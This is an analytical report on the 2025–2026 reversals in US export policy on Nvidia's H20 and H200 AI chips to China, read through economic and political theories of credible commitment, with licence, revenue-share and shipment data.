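# US AI chip sales to China and the reliability of American commitments, 2025–2026

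## What makes a government's threat or promise believable?

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, which restrict what firms may sell abroad and to whom, to keep the most capable AI processors out of China. Most of these processors come from the American chip designer Nvidia. In 2025 and 2026 President Donald Trump's government loosened the controls but, unusually, charged a share of the sales revenue in return. It banned Nvidia's H20 chip, then licensed it for 15% of the revenue, and later allowed sales of the stronger H200 for 25%. Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China in November 2026 and, according to Financial Express (2026), gave no public reason.

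On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it was holding two men whom it accuses of smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China. In the department's statement, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the US attorney in Houston described such chips as "integral to modern military applications". On the same day, as Axios pointed out in *DOJ* (2025), Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and that the government would take a 25% cut. A government can jail smugglers and license approved buyers without strictly contradicting itself. But the payment does not change what the chip can do, so it is hard to see why the H200 would be safe to sell if it was too dangerous in November. Other governments may wonder why the US banned the sales if the chip was never that dangerous.

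Anyone weighing an American threat or promise has to guess whether Washington will do what it says. Economists and political scientists have studied such guesses for decades, mostly in the context of wars and public debts.

### Threats and the assurances inside them

A threat is a statement that one side will impose a penalty if the other does not comply. A promise is a pledge to provide a benefit if the other side does as asked. *Credible Commitments*, a teaching text on strategy, defines both terms in much the same way. A threat burdens the side that makes it only if it fails, because only then must that side carry it out. A promise, by contrast, must be kept when it succeeds, after the other side has already done its part.

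Every threat includes an assurance, which is a promise that the target will not suffer the threatened cost if it complies. In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling gives the example "One more step and I shoot", which stops a man only if he believes that nobody will shoot him once he stops. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling writes that the pain must appear to depend on what the victim does, because someone who expects to die either way has no reason to obey. He also describes sometimes hinting to one of his children that he was about to lose his temper, a threat that failed when another child pointed out that he was already mad.

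Assurances are easier to give when the demand is to refrain from something, because each day that the target complies and goes unpunished is further evidence that the assurance is good. They are harder to give in what Schelling called compellence, which means making someone act or stop what he has already begun. A demand to "move back a mile" makes the target worry that he will be told to move a second mile, and Schelling thought that almost nothing except a long record of keeping one's word could settle that worry in advance. He noted that blackmailers have the same problem. The threatener must also be able to lift the penalty, since otherwise the target gains nothing by complying.

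A government can lift an export ban quickly, which makes the ban useful for bargaining. But it can also reimpose the ban quickly, which is a reason to doubt that any relief Washington offers will last.

Some restrictions are not threats. Schelling distinguishes coercion, which depends on what the victim wants, from brute force, which doesn't, and he includes denying access among the things a country can do by force. A chip ban meant only to hold back Chinese computing power involves no demand on Beijing and no assurance, and it works if it keeps the chips out. A ban meant to win a concession is a threat, and it fails if Beijing expects the ban to stay no matter what Beijing does. The Justice Department's language in December 2025 fits denial, while the 25% fits bargaining. Officials can pursue both aims, but then outsiders can't be sure which aim a ban serves or what would end it.

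### Why a sincere promise can go bad

A promise can fail even when the person who makes it is sincere. The standard demonstration comes from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, whose work the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) explains with a tax example. A government promises a tax cut to firms that invest, and the firms build factories. Because the firms can't undo the investment, the government now gains by withdrawing the tax cut and collecting the revenue. The best policy after the investment differs from the best policy before it, which economists call time inconsistency. Firms can foresee this, so they discount the promise and hold back investment, and the government ends up worse off than if it had less freedom to change its mind.

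A commitment problem arises when a promise fails to persuade because the promiser will later have both the power and a reason to break it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used the idea to explain why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. In his main case, a rising state faces a declining one and wants to avoid war while it is weak, so it would offer generous terms for today and for all the years to come. The later terms are worth much less than today's, because the rising state will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and the declining state will have to give way. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later more than any future attack. The distrust comes from the two states' positions, since neither misreads the other's motives or needs to be especially greedy.

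In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) relates the size of a shift in power to what the rising side can credibly promise. Two sides are dividing a stream of benefits, and each can use force, or some other wasteful kind of power, to lock in a share without the other's consent. Let B be the value of the whole stream and M the amount the rising side will be able to lock in once it is strong. The most it can credibly promise to leave the other side from then on is B − M, because it would never settle for less than it could take. As M grows, the most it can credibly promise shrinks, however warmly the promise is worded.

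In the simplest version, with patient states and a single shift in power, bargaining breaks down when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of winning a war and d is the fraction of the prize that fighting would destroy. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. Below that level the cost of fighting leaves room for a deal.

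The argument so far concerns war, not sales of chips like the H20, but Powell finds the same mechanism in studies of coups, civil wars and politicians who protect a policy from their opponents in ways that make it work less well. His argument requires that power is shifting, that a party cannot bind itself to future behavior, and that there is a wasteful way to secure a share now. For a country that buys chips, the wasteful way would presumably be to build its own, which is slow and expensive but depends much less on anybody's promise.

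### Two remedies

A ruler can make a commitment believable by building a record of keeping his word, or by accepting constraints that penalize him for breaking it or prevent him from doing so, according to North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), a study of seventeenth-century English public finance.

According to North and Weingast's "Constitutions and Commitment", a record of keeping promises has very seldom been enough on its own. A king who hopes to borrow again has a reason to repay, but that reason weakens when he is fighting for survival or finds another lender. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews after Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. The early Stuart kings made little effort to build a record of repayment. In 1604–05 the Crown took a forced loan of £111,891, nominally for one year, and it still owed £20,363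 in December 1609.

The English Crown's promises to lenders became more believable when its power was constrained. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change its agreements, and Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697. England needed money for war during most of those years. The Stuarts had also wanted money badly, but lenders were now willing to supply it.

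Schelling illustrates the same remedy with an army that burns the bridge behind it, so that it cannot retreat and the enemy has to plan accordingly. He describes commitment as getting rid of options that one might later find too attractive. The obvious objection is that a government may need those options, and will regret binding itself to a fixed rule when something unexpected happens. According to the Nobel Prize's account, this is one reason monetary reformers turned to independent central banks rather than fixed rules.

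The objection is a strong one for export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of them, defended allowing H200 sales to China in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the department that writes export rules and grants licences. He argued that controls should evolve with technology. He is surely right on that point, since a fixed list of forbidden chips would soon be out of date. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a revision follows a change in technology or a payment.

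A government's record and the constraints on it can also support each other. North and Weingast see institutions as a complement to reputation that holds when reputation alone would fail. Political scientists still dispute how closely, if at all, governments study one another's records.

### The chips and the licences

AI models learn and run by multiplying very large tables of numbers. Graphics processors suit this work because they carry out thousands of multiplications at once, and a developer with more or better ones can train larger models and serve more users. Nvidia's relevant chips, from weakest to strongest, are the H20, the H200, Blackwell and Rubin. The H20 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and Blackwell and Rubin are the two generations after it.

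The H20's peak speed is roughly 300 trillion eight-bit operations a second, and the H200's is roughly 2,000 trillion. The two chips are much closer in memory, so the H20 is better at running finished models than at training new ones. US regulators rate chips by total processing performance, which is peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip handles. The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800. Chips must score below 21,000 to qualify for the policy that BIS adopted in January 2026 (JD Supra, 2026). The H200 and AMD's MI325X score below that limit, while Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chips score well above it.

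The controls of October 2022 covered chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with the same speed but slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed and instead set limits on total processing performance and on performance relative to a chip's size. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new limits, but in 2025 Washington banned the chip and then licensed it.

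A company can still sell a controlled chip if it applies to BIS for a licence and BIS grants it. Its chances depend on the review policy in force. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse applications unless they see a special reason to approve, while under case-by-case review they judge each application against stated conditions.

BIS's January 2026 final rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, moved the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. One condition is that an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips before export. The change applies only to exports from the United States. Applications to re-export an H200 to China from a third country, or to transfer one within China, still face a presumption of denial, as the law firm Covington notes in *U.S.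 Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

Under case-by-case review, a Chinese buyer may be allowed to buy the chips but is not guaranteed them, and Beijing can still block chips that the United States has licensed. The January rule took effect the day it was published, which suggests how quickly the terms of access can change.

### The promise to share

A sharing promise is a pledge by a country leading in AI to give others access to the technology's benefits once its lead is secure. Countries that believed the pledge would have less reason to race or obstruct the leader, but they would have to decide whether to believe it before the leader had delivered anything.

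By Powell's reasoning, the pledge to share starts out weak, because the larger the leader's lead, the more it could keep for itself and the less it can credibly offer to give away. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a related pledge, that a United States with overwhelmingly powerful AI would not use it to threaten the survival of other states. Patell and Guest see one difficulty in the penalty for breaking such a pledge, which may look heavy today but trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Another is that the people who made the pledge may have left office or changed their minds by the time it matters. They think credible restraint is hard to achieve if everyone is certain that the United States will gain such power alone, but more feasible under realistic uncertainty about American capabilities and intentions. Sharing looks harder than restraint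 in one respect, because it requires the leader to keep giving for years to countries that may no longer have much to offer in return, rather than only to hold back.

Nobody can test a promise to share AI in advance, but other governments can watch how Washington handles access to AI now. Chip sales to China are an unusually well-documented case. The comparison is loose, because a chip licence was never a pledge to share anything, and a government might well treat a commercial concession to a rival more lightly than a formal commitment to the world. Still, the same government would be deciding about the same technology, and China would again be a recipient that many in Washington would prefer to keep behind.

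## How did US policy on the H20 chip change during 2025?

At the start of 2025, Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence because it had designed the chip to stay within the October 2023 export limits. In April, the US government began requiring a licence, and sales stopped. In August, it started granting licences, and officials told Nvidia they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue.

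Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April, about a tenth of its revenue for that quarter. It made all of those sales in about ten weeks, before the licence requirement began.

By setting limits on chip exports, the government implied that companies could sell chips that stayed under them, and Nvidia had spent money on that basis. But the government had never promised to keep the limits unchanged. It had already changed them once, in October 2023, so Nvidia had fair warning that it could do so again.

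### The licence requirement of April

On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to ship the H20 to China, Hong Kong, Macau and a group of other restricted countries, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there. Nvidia (2025) explained to shareholders that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast a chip reads and writes its memory), interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips), or a combination of the two.

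Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with limits on processing power, but the new rule restricted the features in which the chip was still strong. It revived a version of the earlier test of link speed between chips, with the H20's own performance as the threshold. Because the rule named the H20, Nvidia could do very little to design around it, as it had done with the published numerical limits.

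Officials told Nvidia they were worried that the chips might be sold or diverted for use in a Chinese supercomputer. That worry had some basis. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quoted one group's view that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had probably trained its V3 model on a supercomputer that breached existing US restrictions.

On 14 April officials added that the licence requirement would last for "the indefinite future". Nvidia announced the same day that it planned to build as much as $500 billion worth of AI servers in the United States, but this did not exempt it from the requirement. Although the requirement was not formally a ban, nobody outside the government knew whether officials would approve any applications.

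According to Data Center Dynamics, the decision also contradicted press reports from earlier that week that the government was dropping the idea of new H20 curbs after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. The government had not announced a reprieve, so the reports may have been wrong, or the government may have dropped the idea and changed its mind within a day or two.

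### What the requirement cost Nvidia

The two figures reported for Nvidia's H20 write-down are a forecast of $5.5 billion and a final charge of $4.5 billion. In a filing on 15 April, with twelve days left in the quarter, Nvidia warned of charges of "up to approximately $5.5 billion" for H20 inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. News stories such as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported about $5.5 billion as the expected charge. Nvidia booked $4.5 billion and has used that figure in its filings since.

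Nvidia also could not ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, according to a company statement that TipRanks reproduced. Adding this to the write-down would overstate the loss, because the $2.5 billion is revenue before costs, and the write-down may already include the cost of making some of the same chips. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, is a better measure of the damage. Nvidia's adjusted gross margin was 61.0% for the quarter and would have been 71.3% without the H20 charge.

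In its November quarterly report, Nvidia warned investors that new export controls may cover an advanced American chip by the time it is ready for sale and leave the maker with unsold stock, as had happened with the H20. Nvidia would benefit from fewer controls, so it has a reason to stress this risk. But it did take a charge on the H20, and a firm that has lost money this way has less reason to believe that staying within the next set of limits will protect it.

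### The July announcement and the August licences

In July, Nvidia announced that the US government had said it would allow H20 sales to resume (Reuters, *Nvidia, AMD Forced to Pay US 15% of China AI Chip Sales*, 2025). Nvidia's rival AMD received similar word about its MI308, another chip for the Chinese market (AP, 2025). *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) described this as a quiet policy reversal about three months after the halt.

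At that point Nvidia had a statement of intent but no licences. Officials started reviewing applications only in late July, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Huang met Trump at the White House on 6 August, and the Commerce Department began issuing H20 licences on 8 August.

On Sunday 10 August, it became public that Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and that AMD would pay the same share for the MI308. Lowenkron and Sasso (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, confirmed an earlier Financial Times story on the terms through a person familiar with the matter. A US official also confirmed them to Reuters that day. Another official confirmed them to AP, anonymously because the government had not formally announced the policy.

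The Financial Times's sources described the payments as a condition of the licences, according to The Decoder, and export control experts told the newspaper that they knew of no precedent. DW reported that Huang had agreed to the share when he met Trump. If so, Nvidia waited some weeks while officials looked at its applications, then got its licences two days after its chief executive agreed to pay. On the public record, the government assured Nvidia in July that sales could resume and added the charge in August, though the company may have known about the charge earlier.

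From then on, Chinese buyers had transactional access to the H20, meaning that the executive branch permits purchases in return for a payment or concession and can withdraw that permission. Unusually, Nvidia, the American seller, was to make the payment, although it could try to recover the money by raising its prices.

### How Trump described the deal

Trump confirmed the arrangement at a White House news conference on 11 August (AP, *We negotiated a little deal*, 2025). *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (Ruwitch, 2025), an NPR report, gives the fullest account of his remarks. Trump said that Huang asked him to ease the restrictions and that he replied, "I want you to pay us as a country something", because he was giving Nvidia "a release". He said he asked for 20% and Huang talked him down to 15%.

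The charge fell by a quarter during one conversation. In his account, Trump did not tie either number to the risk from the chip, the cost of policing its use or the harm to American security if it were diverted. He also suggested that he might negotiate over a weakened version of Blackwell, a chip he called "super-duper advanced".

A second account of the bargaining came from Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators in December 2026 that Trump had personally negotiated the government's share with Huang. The newsletter The Intellectualist reported this in *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (2026). The claim is second-hand and comes from a political opponent, but it fits what Trump had said in public. Meeks also said that Teter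 thought the payment unlawful, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026).

At the time, an Nvidia spokesperson told NPR that the company follows the rules the government sets, but would not confirm the 15%.

### Why the official reasons conflict

In April, officials wanted to keep the H20 out of Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia had not changed the chip by August, when the president called it "obsolete" and said it was "an old chip that China already has" in a different form and under a different name.

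Trump's description of the H20 as "obsolete" seems wrong given how much Chinese customers were buying. The chip was certainly well behind Nvidia's best, but customers had just bought $4.6 billion of H20s in about ten weeks. HotHardware's *NVIDIA, AMD To Pay 15% Of Chinese H20 And MI308 AI Chip* includes an estimate that Nvidia would have sold around 1.5 million of them, worth about $23 billion, without a ban. The best case for the August decision is that officials had learned over the summer that Chinese companies could make something equivalent, so a ban would cost Nvidia its sales and deny China very little. But companies don't usually spend that much on something they can already get at home.

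Another possible explanation is the trade dispute with China. AP attributed the April halt to national security, while Lowenkron and Sasso wrote that the government froze the sales as trade tensions with China spiked. Both could be true, but if the government was both denying China the chip and bargaining over it, outsiders had to guess what would end the restriction. In April, Nvidia relayed the government's mention of a risk and an indefinite duration, but no demand on Beijing. When Trump explained the release in August, he cited a request from Huang and a payment by Nvidia. Washington may well have been bargaining with Beijing over the chip too. If so, Trump's public explanation didn't tell Beijing what its own concessions had achieved.

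Revenue was the reason Trump stated most plainly. Fortune (2025) reported that by late August Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies that hoped to sell sensitive technology to China. If the government gains when it relaxes a control, it also has a motive to impose controls that it can later relax for money. There is no evidence that anyone planned the April requirement for this purpose, and the four months without sales would have made such a plan expensive. Still, a company that receives the next security notice may reasonably wonder whether the government would relax the restriction in exchange for money.

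Nvidia gave a different reason for selling, which was to keep customers on American technology. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, told investors in August that America's AI technology could become the world's standard if the country competed globally. On this view, China should buy as many American chips as possible, so that its developers build their software around them and find it hard to switch. A charge on each sale works against that aim by either raising the customer's price or cutting Nvidia's earnings. Nvidia warned that a revenue share would help competitors who did not have to pay one. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the April notice, since a chip that wins over Chinese developers is presumably useful to them.

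### Did Nvidia ever pay the 15%?

Although Trump had confirmed the deal more than two weeks earlier, Kress told investors on 27 August that officials had expressed an "expectation" of a 15% share of revenue but that the government had published no regulation requiring it. Several Chinese customers held licences, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. In a filing quoted by Capital Brief, the company added that any request for a share of revenue might expose it to litigation.

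Nvidia left the H20 out of its sales forecast for the next quarter. According to Fortune (2025), it estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. The issues were not resolved, and on 19 November Nvidia reported total H20 revenue of about $50 million under the August licences. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese firms from buying the chip. Nvidia's total revenue from customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong fell to $3.0 billion in the quarter to October, from $8.1 billion a year earlier.

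The November report is the best evidence on the payment. Nvidia now wrote that officials expected "15% or more", a vaguer figure than in August, and repeated that the government had published no regulation. It added that it might be unable to pass the cost on to customers if it managed to sell licensed products in China and the government adopted a rule requiring a share. This conditional wording suggests that Nvidia had not already been paying.

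Later filings also suggest this. In the February 2026 annual report, Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reported about $60 million in H20 revenue under the licences and mentioned no 15% share alongside that figure. When Nvidia (2026) discussed its results that August, it mentioned the H20 only in connection with the earlier $4.5 billion charge.

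The government therefore probably never collected its share of H20 revenue. Even if it did, 15% of $60 million is $9 million. HotHardware had estimated that the government would receive $3.45 billion, based on $23 billion of sales.

### Counting the reversals

A reversal here means an official change in whether Nvidia may sell the H20 to a given buyer, or on what terms. The table counts days from 9 April, when the government told Nvidia about the licence requirement.

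| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after 9 April | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | Government requires a licence for the H20 | 0 | Yes |
| 14 April | Officials say the requirement will last indefinitely | 5 | No |
| July | Nvidia announces that sales may resume | About 90 | No |
| 6 August | Huang meets Trump | 119 | No |
| 8 August | Commerce Department issues the first licences | 121 | Yes |
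| 10 August | Press reports disclose the 15% | 123 | No |
| 11 August | Trump confirms the 15% | 124 | No |

US policy therefore reversed twice, 121 days apart. Nvidia's annual report lists the same two changes in its summary of the H20's year. Nvidia still could not ship any H20s without a licence after the July announcement, so that announcement is not counted as a reversal. According to the Financial Times, the 15% revenue share was a condition of the 8 August licences, so it is not counted separately. The later dates are when the public learned of it.

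Other counts are defensible. If a government's assurance counts as a change of policy, July is included and there are three reversals, with gaps of about three months and about one month. Including the reported reprieve of early April would make four. Ruwitch reports something similar as fact, writing that Trump allowed H20 sales in the spring and paused plans for further restrictions. That is hard to reconcile with the notice Nvidia received on 9 April, and there was no official announcement to date the reprieve from.

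## How were H200 sales to China opened and then halted?

About seven months passed between Trump's announcement that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and the first deliveries that a US official confirmed. Four months later, Nvidia stopped shipping. Washington had closed and then reopened the Chinese market for the H20, but there is no public record that it closed the market for the H200 after opening it.

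### The announcement and the argument about Huawei

On 8 December 2025 Trump wrote on social media that he had told China's president, Xi Jinping, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers in China and other countries", on conditions meant to protect national security. Huang had visited Washington the week before to lobby for the sales, according to The National's *Nvidia and Trump criticised after China H200 announcement* (2025). The H20's release had also followed an appeal from Huang, but this time Trump presented the decision as something he had told a foreign leader. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said Trump was desperate to "get a deal with President Xi".

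If this was a concession to Xi, it was vague, because Trump did not say how many chips China could buy or for how long, and he left officials to work out the conditions.

Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* attributes the decision to the progress of Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend processors compete with Nvidia's. It reports that, after months of internal debate, officials apparently concluded that H200 sales could slow China's push to make its own chips, as long as the more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips remained unavailable to China.

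In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a press report on the evidence behind this view. According to the report, White House officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a comparable system built from Blackwell chips. They had also seen estimates that Huawei would make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

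The committee objected that Huawei gets such results by linking ever larger numbers of weaker chips. The product names support this, since Huawei's system has 384 processors and Nvidia's has 72. If the two systems perform equally, one Blackwell chip matches more than five Ascends, and three million Ascends would match roughly 560,000 Blackwells. That is a lot of computing power, so the officials' point about Huawei's output has some merit. But equal performance between the systems is weak evidence that Huawei's chip had caught up with Nvidia's.

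Relaxing US controls because Chinese chips are improving also gives Beijing a strong reason to keep improving them.

### The conditions in the January rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. To get case-by-case review, a chip must stay under the performance limit of 21,000, have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The exporter must then meet conditions on American supply, volume, the buyer and testing.

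The exporter must certify that selling to China will not delay any existing or new order from an American customer, and that production for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States. Taken literally, the second promise is demanding, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the H200, also manufactures Nvidia's newer chips. Congress had recently considered a broader provision that would have made chip companies serve American firms before any foreign customer. Nvidia opposed the provision, and legislators removed it from the annual defence law, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

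The volume cap is 50% of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. BIS counts shipments from the chip's US launch to the date of the licence application. If US customers had received a million H200s by then, Nvidia could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The cap is measured in units shipped in the rule's introduction, but in total processing performance in its binding text. For a single model, both measures give the same limit, because every H200 has the same total processing performance.

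The cap also rules out the approach that produced the H20, which Nvidia designed only for China. Sales to China are limited to half of a chip's American sales, so Nvidia can use this route only for chips that Americans also buy.

The conditions on buyers are the longest. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work. No company on the US trade blacklist may take part in the sale or use the chips remotely. The buyer must describe how it screens its customers and secures its premises. The exporter must also give BIS a list of any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's approval to pass models trained on the chips to users it has not disclosed.

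Finally, a laboratory headquartered in the United States with no financial stake in the sale must test every shipment in the United States, though it can test a sample from each batch. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule said these tests verify "performance and security", but the binding text requires the laboratory to confirm only the chip's technical specifications. Because the testing takes place in the United States, chips made in Taiwan must enter the country on their way to China, and the US government collects its 25% as a tariff when they do.

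Much of this relies on what the exporter certifies, and the exporter relies on what its customers tell it. BIS said it would routinely check the certifications. It also gave itself an easy way to interrupt sales, since it can disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason". Any exporter using that laboratory then loses case-by-case review until it names another laboratory.

### Chinese companies' comments on the conditions

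Some prospective buyers had a chance to comment on these safeguards. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, described the process to four members of Congress on 2 December 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee later supplied a summary of his testimony. According to that summary, the Commerce Department sent Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026. Nvidia then asked Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, for comments, and the companies sent back edits.

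Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, asked Teter to join a call with US agencies and summarise what the Chinese companies wanted. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of the companies' proposed changes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*.

If these were the conditions in the January rule, the timing is puzzling, because Nvidia had at most two weeks of 2026 to consult its customers. The conversation may instead have been about the terms of individual licences, which BIS was still working out after the rule appeared.

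If the summary is right, Chinese buyers were able to send in edits on the safeguards, although BIS issued the rule without giving the American public a comment period, as export control law allows. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, and BIS could have learned from the buyers which conditions a Chinese data centre could meet.

### From licences to deliveries

On 24 February 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Weak demand does not explain the lack of sales, since Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each after the January rule, while Nvidia had roughly 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters figures cited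 by Forkast.

By mid-May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, JD.com, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). Huang travelled to Beijing with Trump that month, hoping to persuade the Chinese government to let the chips in.

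The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* put the limit at 75,000 chips per buyer, which implies a maximum of about 750,000 in total. Later press reports gave a limit of up to 100,000. The licence records that Congress released in November support the lower figure, at least for Nvidia's licences up to May.

Kessler gave the first official report of deliveries on 14 July, when he told the House committee that "very few shipments" had taken place under licences for the H200 and its equivalents, according to the South China Morning Post. BIS was still clearing buyers for the H200, and Forkast, again citing Reuters, named ZTE Kangxun Telecom and the server maker Maginfra as new additions.

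In August, ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s on the mainland. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Eight months after Trump's post, the US government was no longer the main obstacle to sales.

### What the licence records contained

Export licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to publish applications for AI chips bound for China. The committee announced the release in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026).

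The records cover December 2025 to 11 May 2026. In that period companies asked to sell 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs, AMD's equivalent, to China, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. Some coverage mistakenly gave 3.4 million as the number approved. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) and RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) break down the approvals by buyer.

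| Buyer, with subsidiaries | Chips approved by 11 May 2026 | Joined the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| ByteDance | About 150,000 | Not flagged by the committee |
| Didi (ride-hailing) | 99,780 | Not flagged by the committee |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu (internet search) | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD (cars) | 4,000 | June 2026 |

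These six buyers account for about 522,000 chips, or nearly three-fifths of the total. Tencent's approvals were split evenly between Nvidia and AMD, and ByteDance's were split roughly evenly. A buyer could therefore double its allowance by buying from both suppliers.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips went to companies the Pentagon has listed, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. He doubted that Commerce had carried out any serious security review. His percentage is correct for the list in November, but the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June, after BIS had approved their licences. Tencent, the fourth listed company, was the only one on the list when BIS made its decisions, and it received 17% of the chips.

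That is still a large share for a company the Pentagon had listed more than a year earlier. The Pentagon's list is separate from Commerce's trade blacklist, so being on it did not automatically disqualify Tencent under the January rule. Commerce responded to the criticism by citing that rule and its added security requirements.

There is better evidence that the buyer checks were weak. According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD described the risk that chips would be diverted as "low" in every application. Many of Nvidia's applications named Maginfra or Beijing New Matrix as companies that might install the equipment. Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that when New York Times reporters visited the two companies' offices in China, the offices were empty and nobody there had heard of either firm. Nvidia said that all its shipments were legal and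 authorised.

Reuters also reported that a blacklisted Chinese university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army had bought H200s in October 2026. The checks failed if the university got the chips from a licensed buyer, but the licensing conditions never applied to them if it got them from smugglers.

### How many chips actually shipped?

Approval allowed Nvidia and AMD to ship, but all the approved orders were still marked "not shipped" in the records. The best later evidence of shipments is Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026.

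At the reported price of $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, roughly a tenth of the number BIS had approved for both companies by May. The true number could be lower, because the $2.4 billion also covers other licensed Hopper products, according to Financial Express. It could also be higher, because Nvidia may have shipped some chips before that quarter began.

This estimate is hard to reconcile with Reuters' report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At the same price, those chips would be worth about $16 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet sold most of them, or had recorded the sales elsewhere. Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, which fits the smaller total better.

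### November 2026

On 16 November BIS issued the remote access rule, which restricts foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The rule did not withdraw the licences for selling H200s directly to China.

The next day Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China". She had left such sales out of the company's forecast. She did not explain the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reported that she did not say whether it was permanent. Nvidia also announced a new board committee on national security and export controls.

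Huang had resigned the week before, after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November.

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the House committee published the licence records. Nvidia responded that its licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it had since stopped shipping the chips, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

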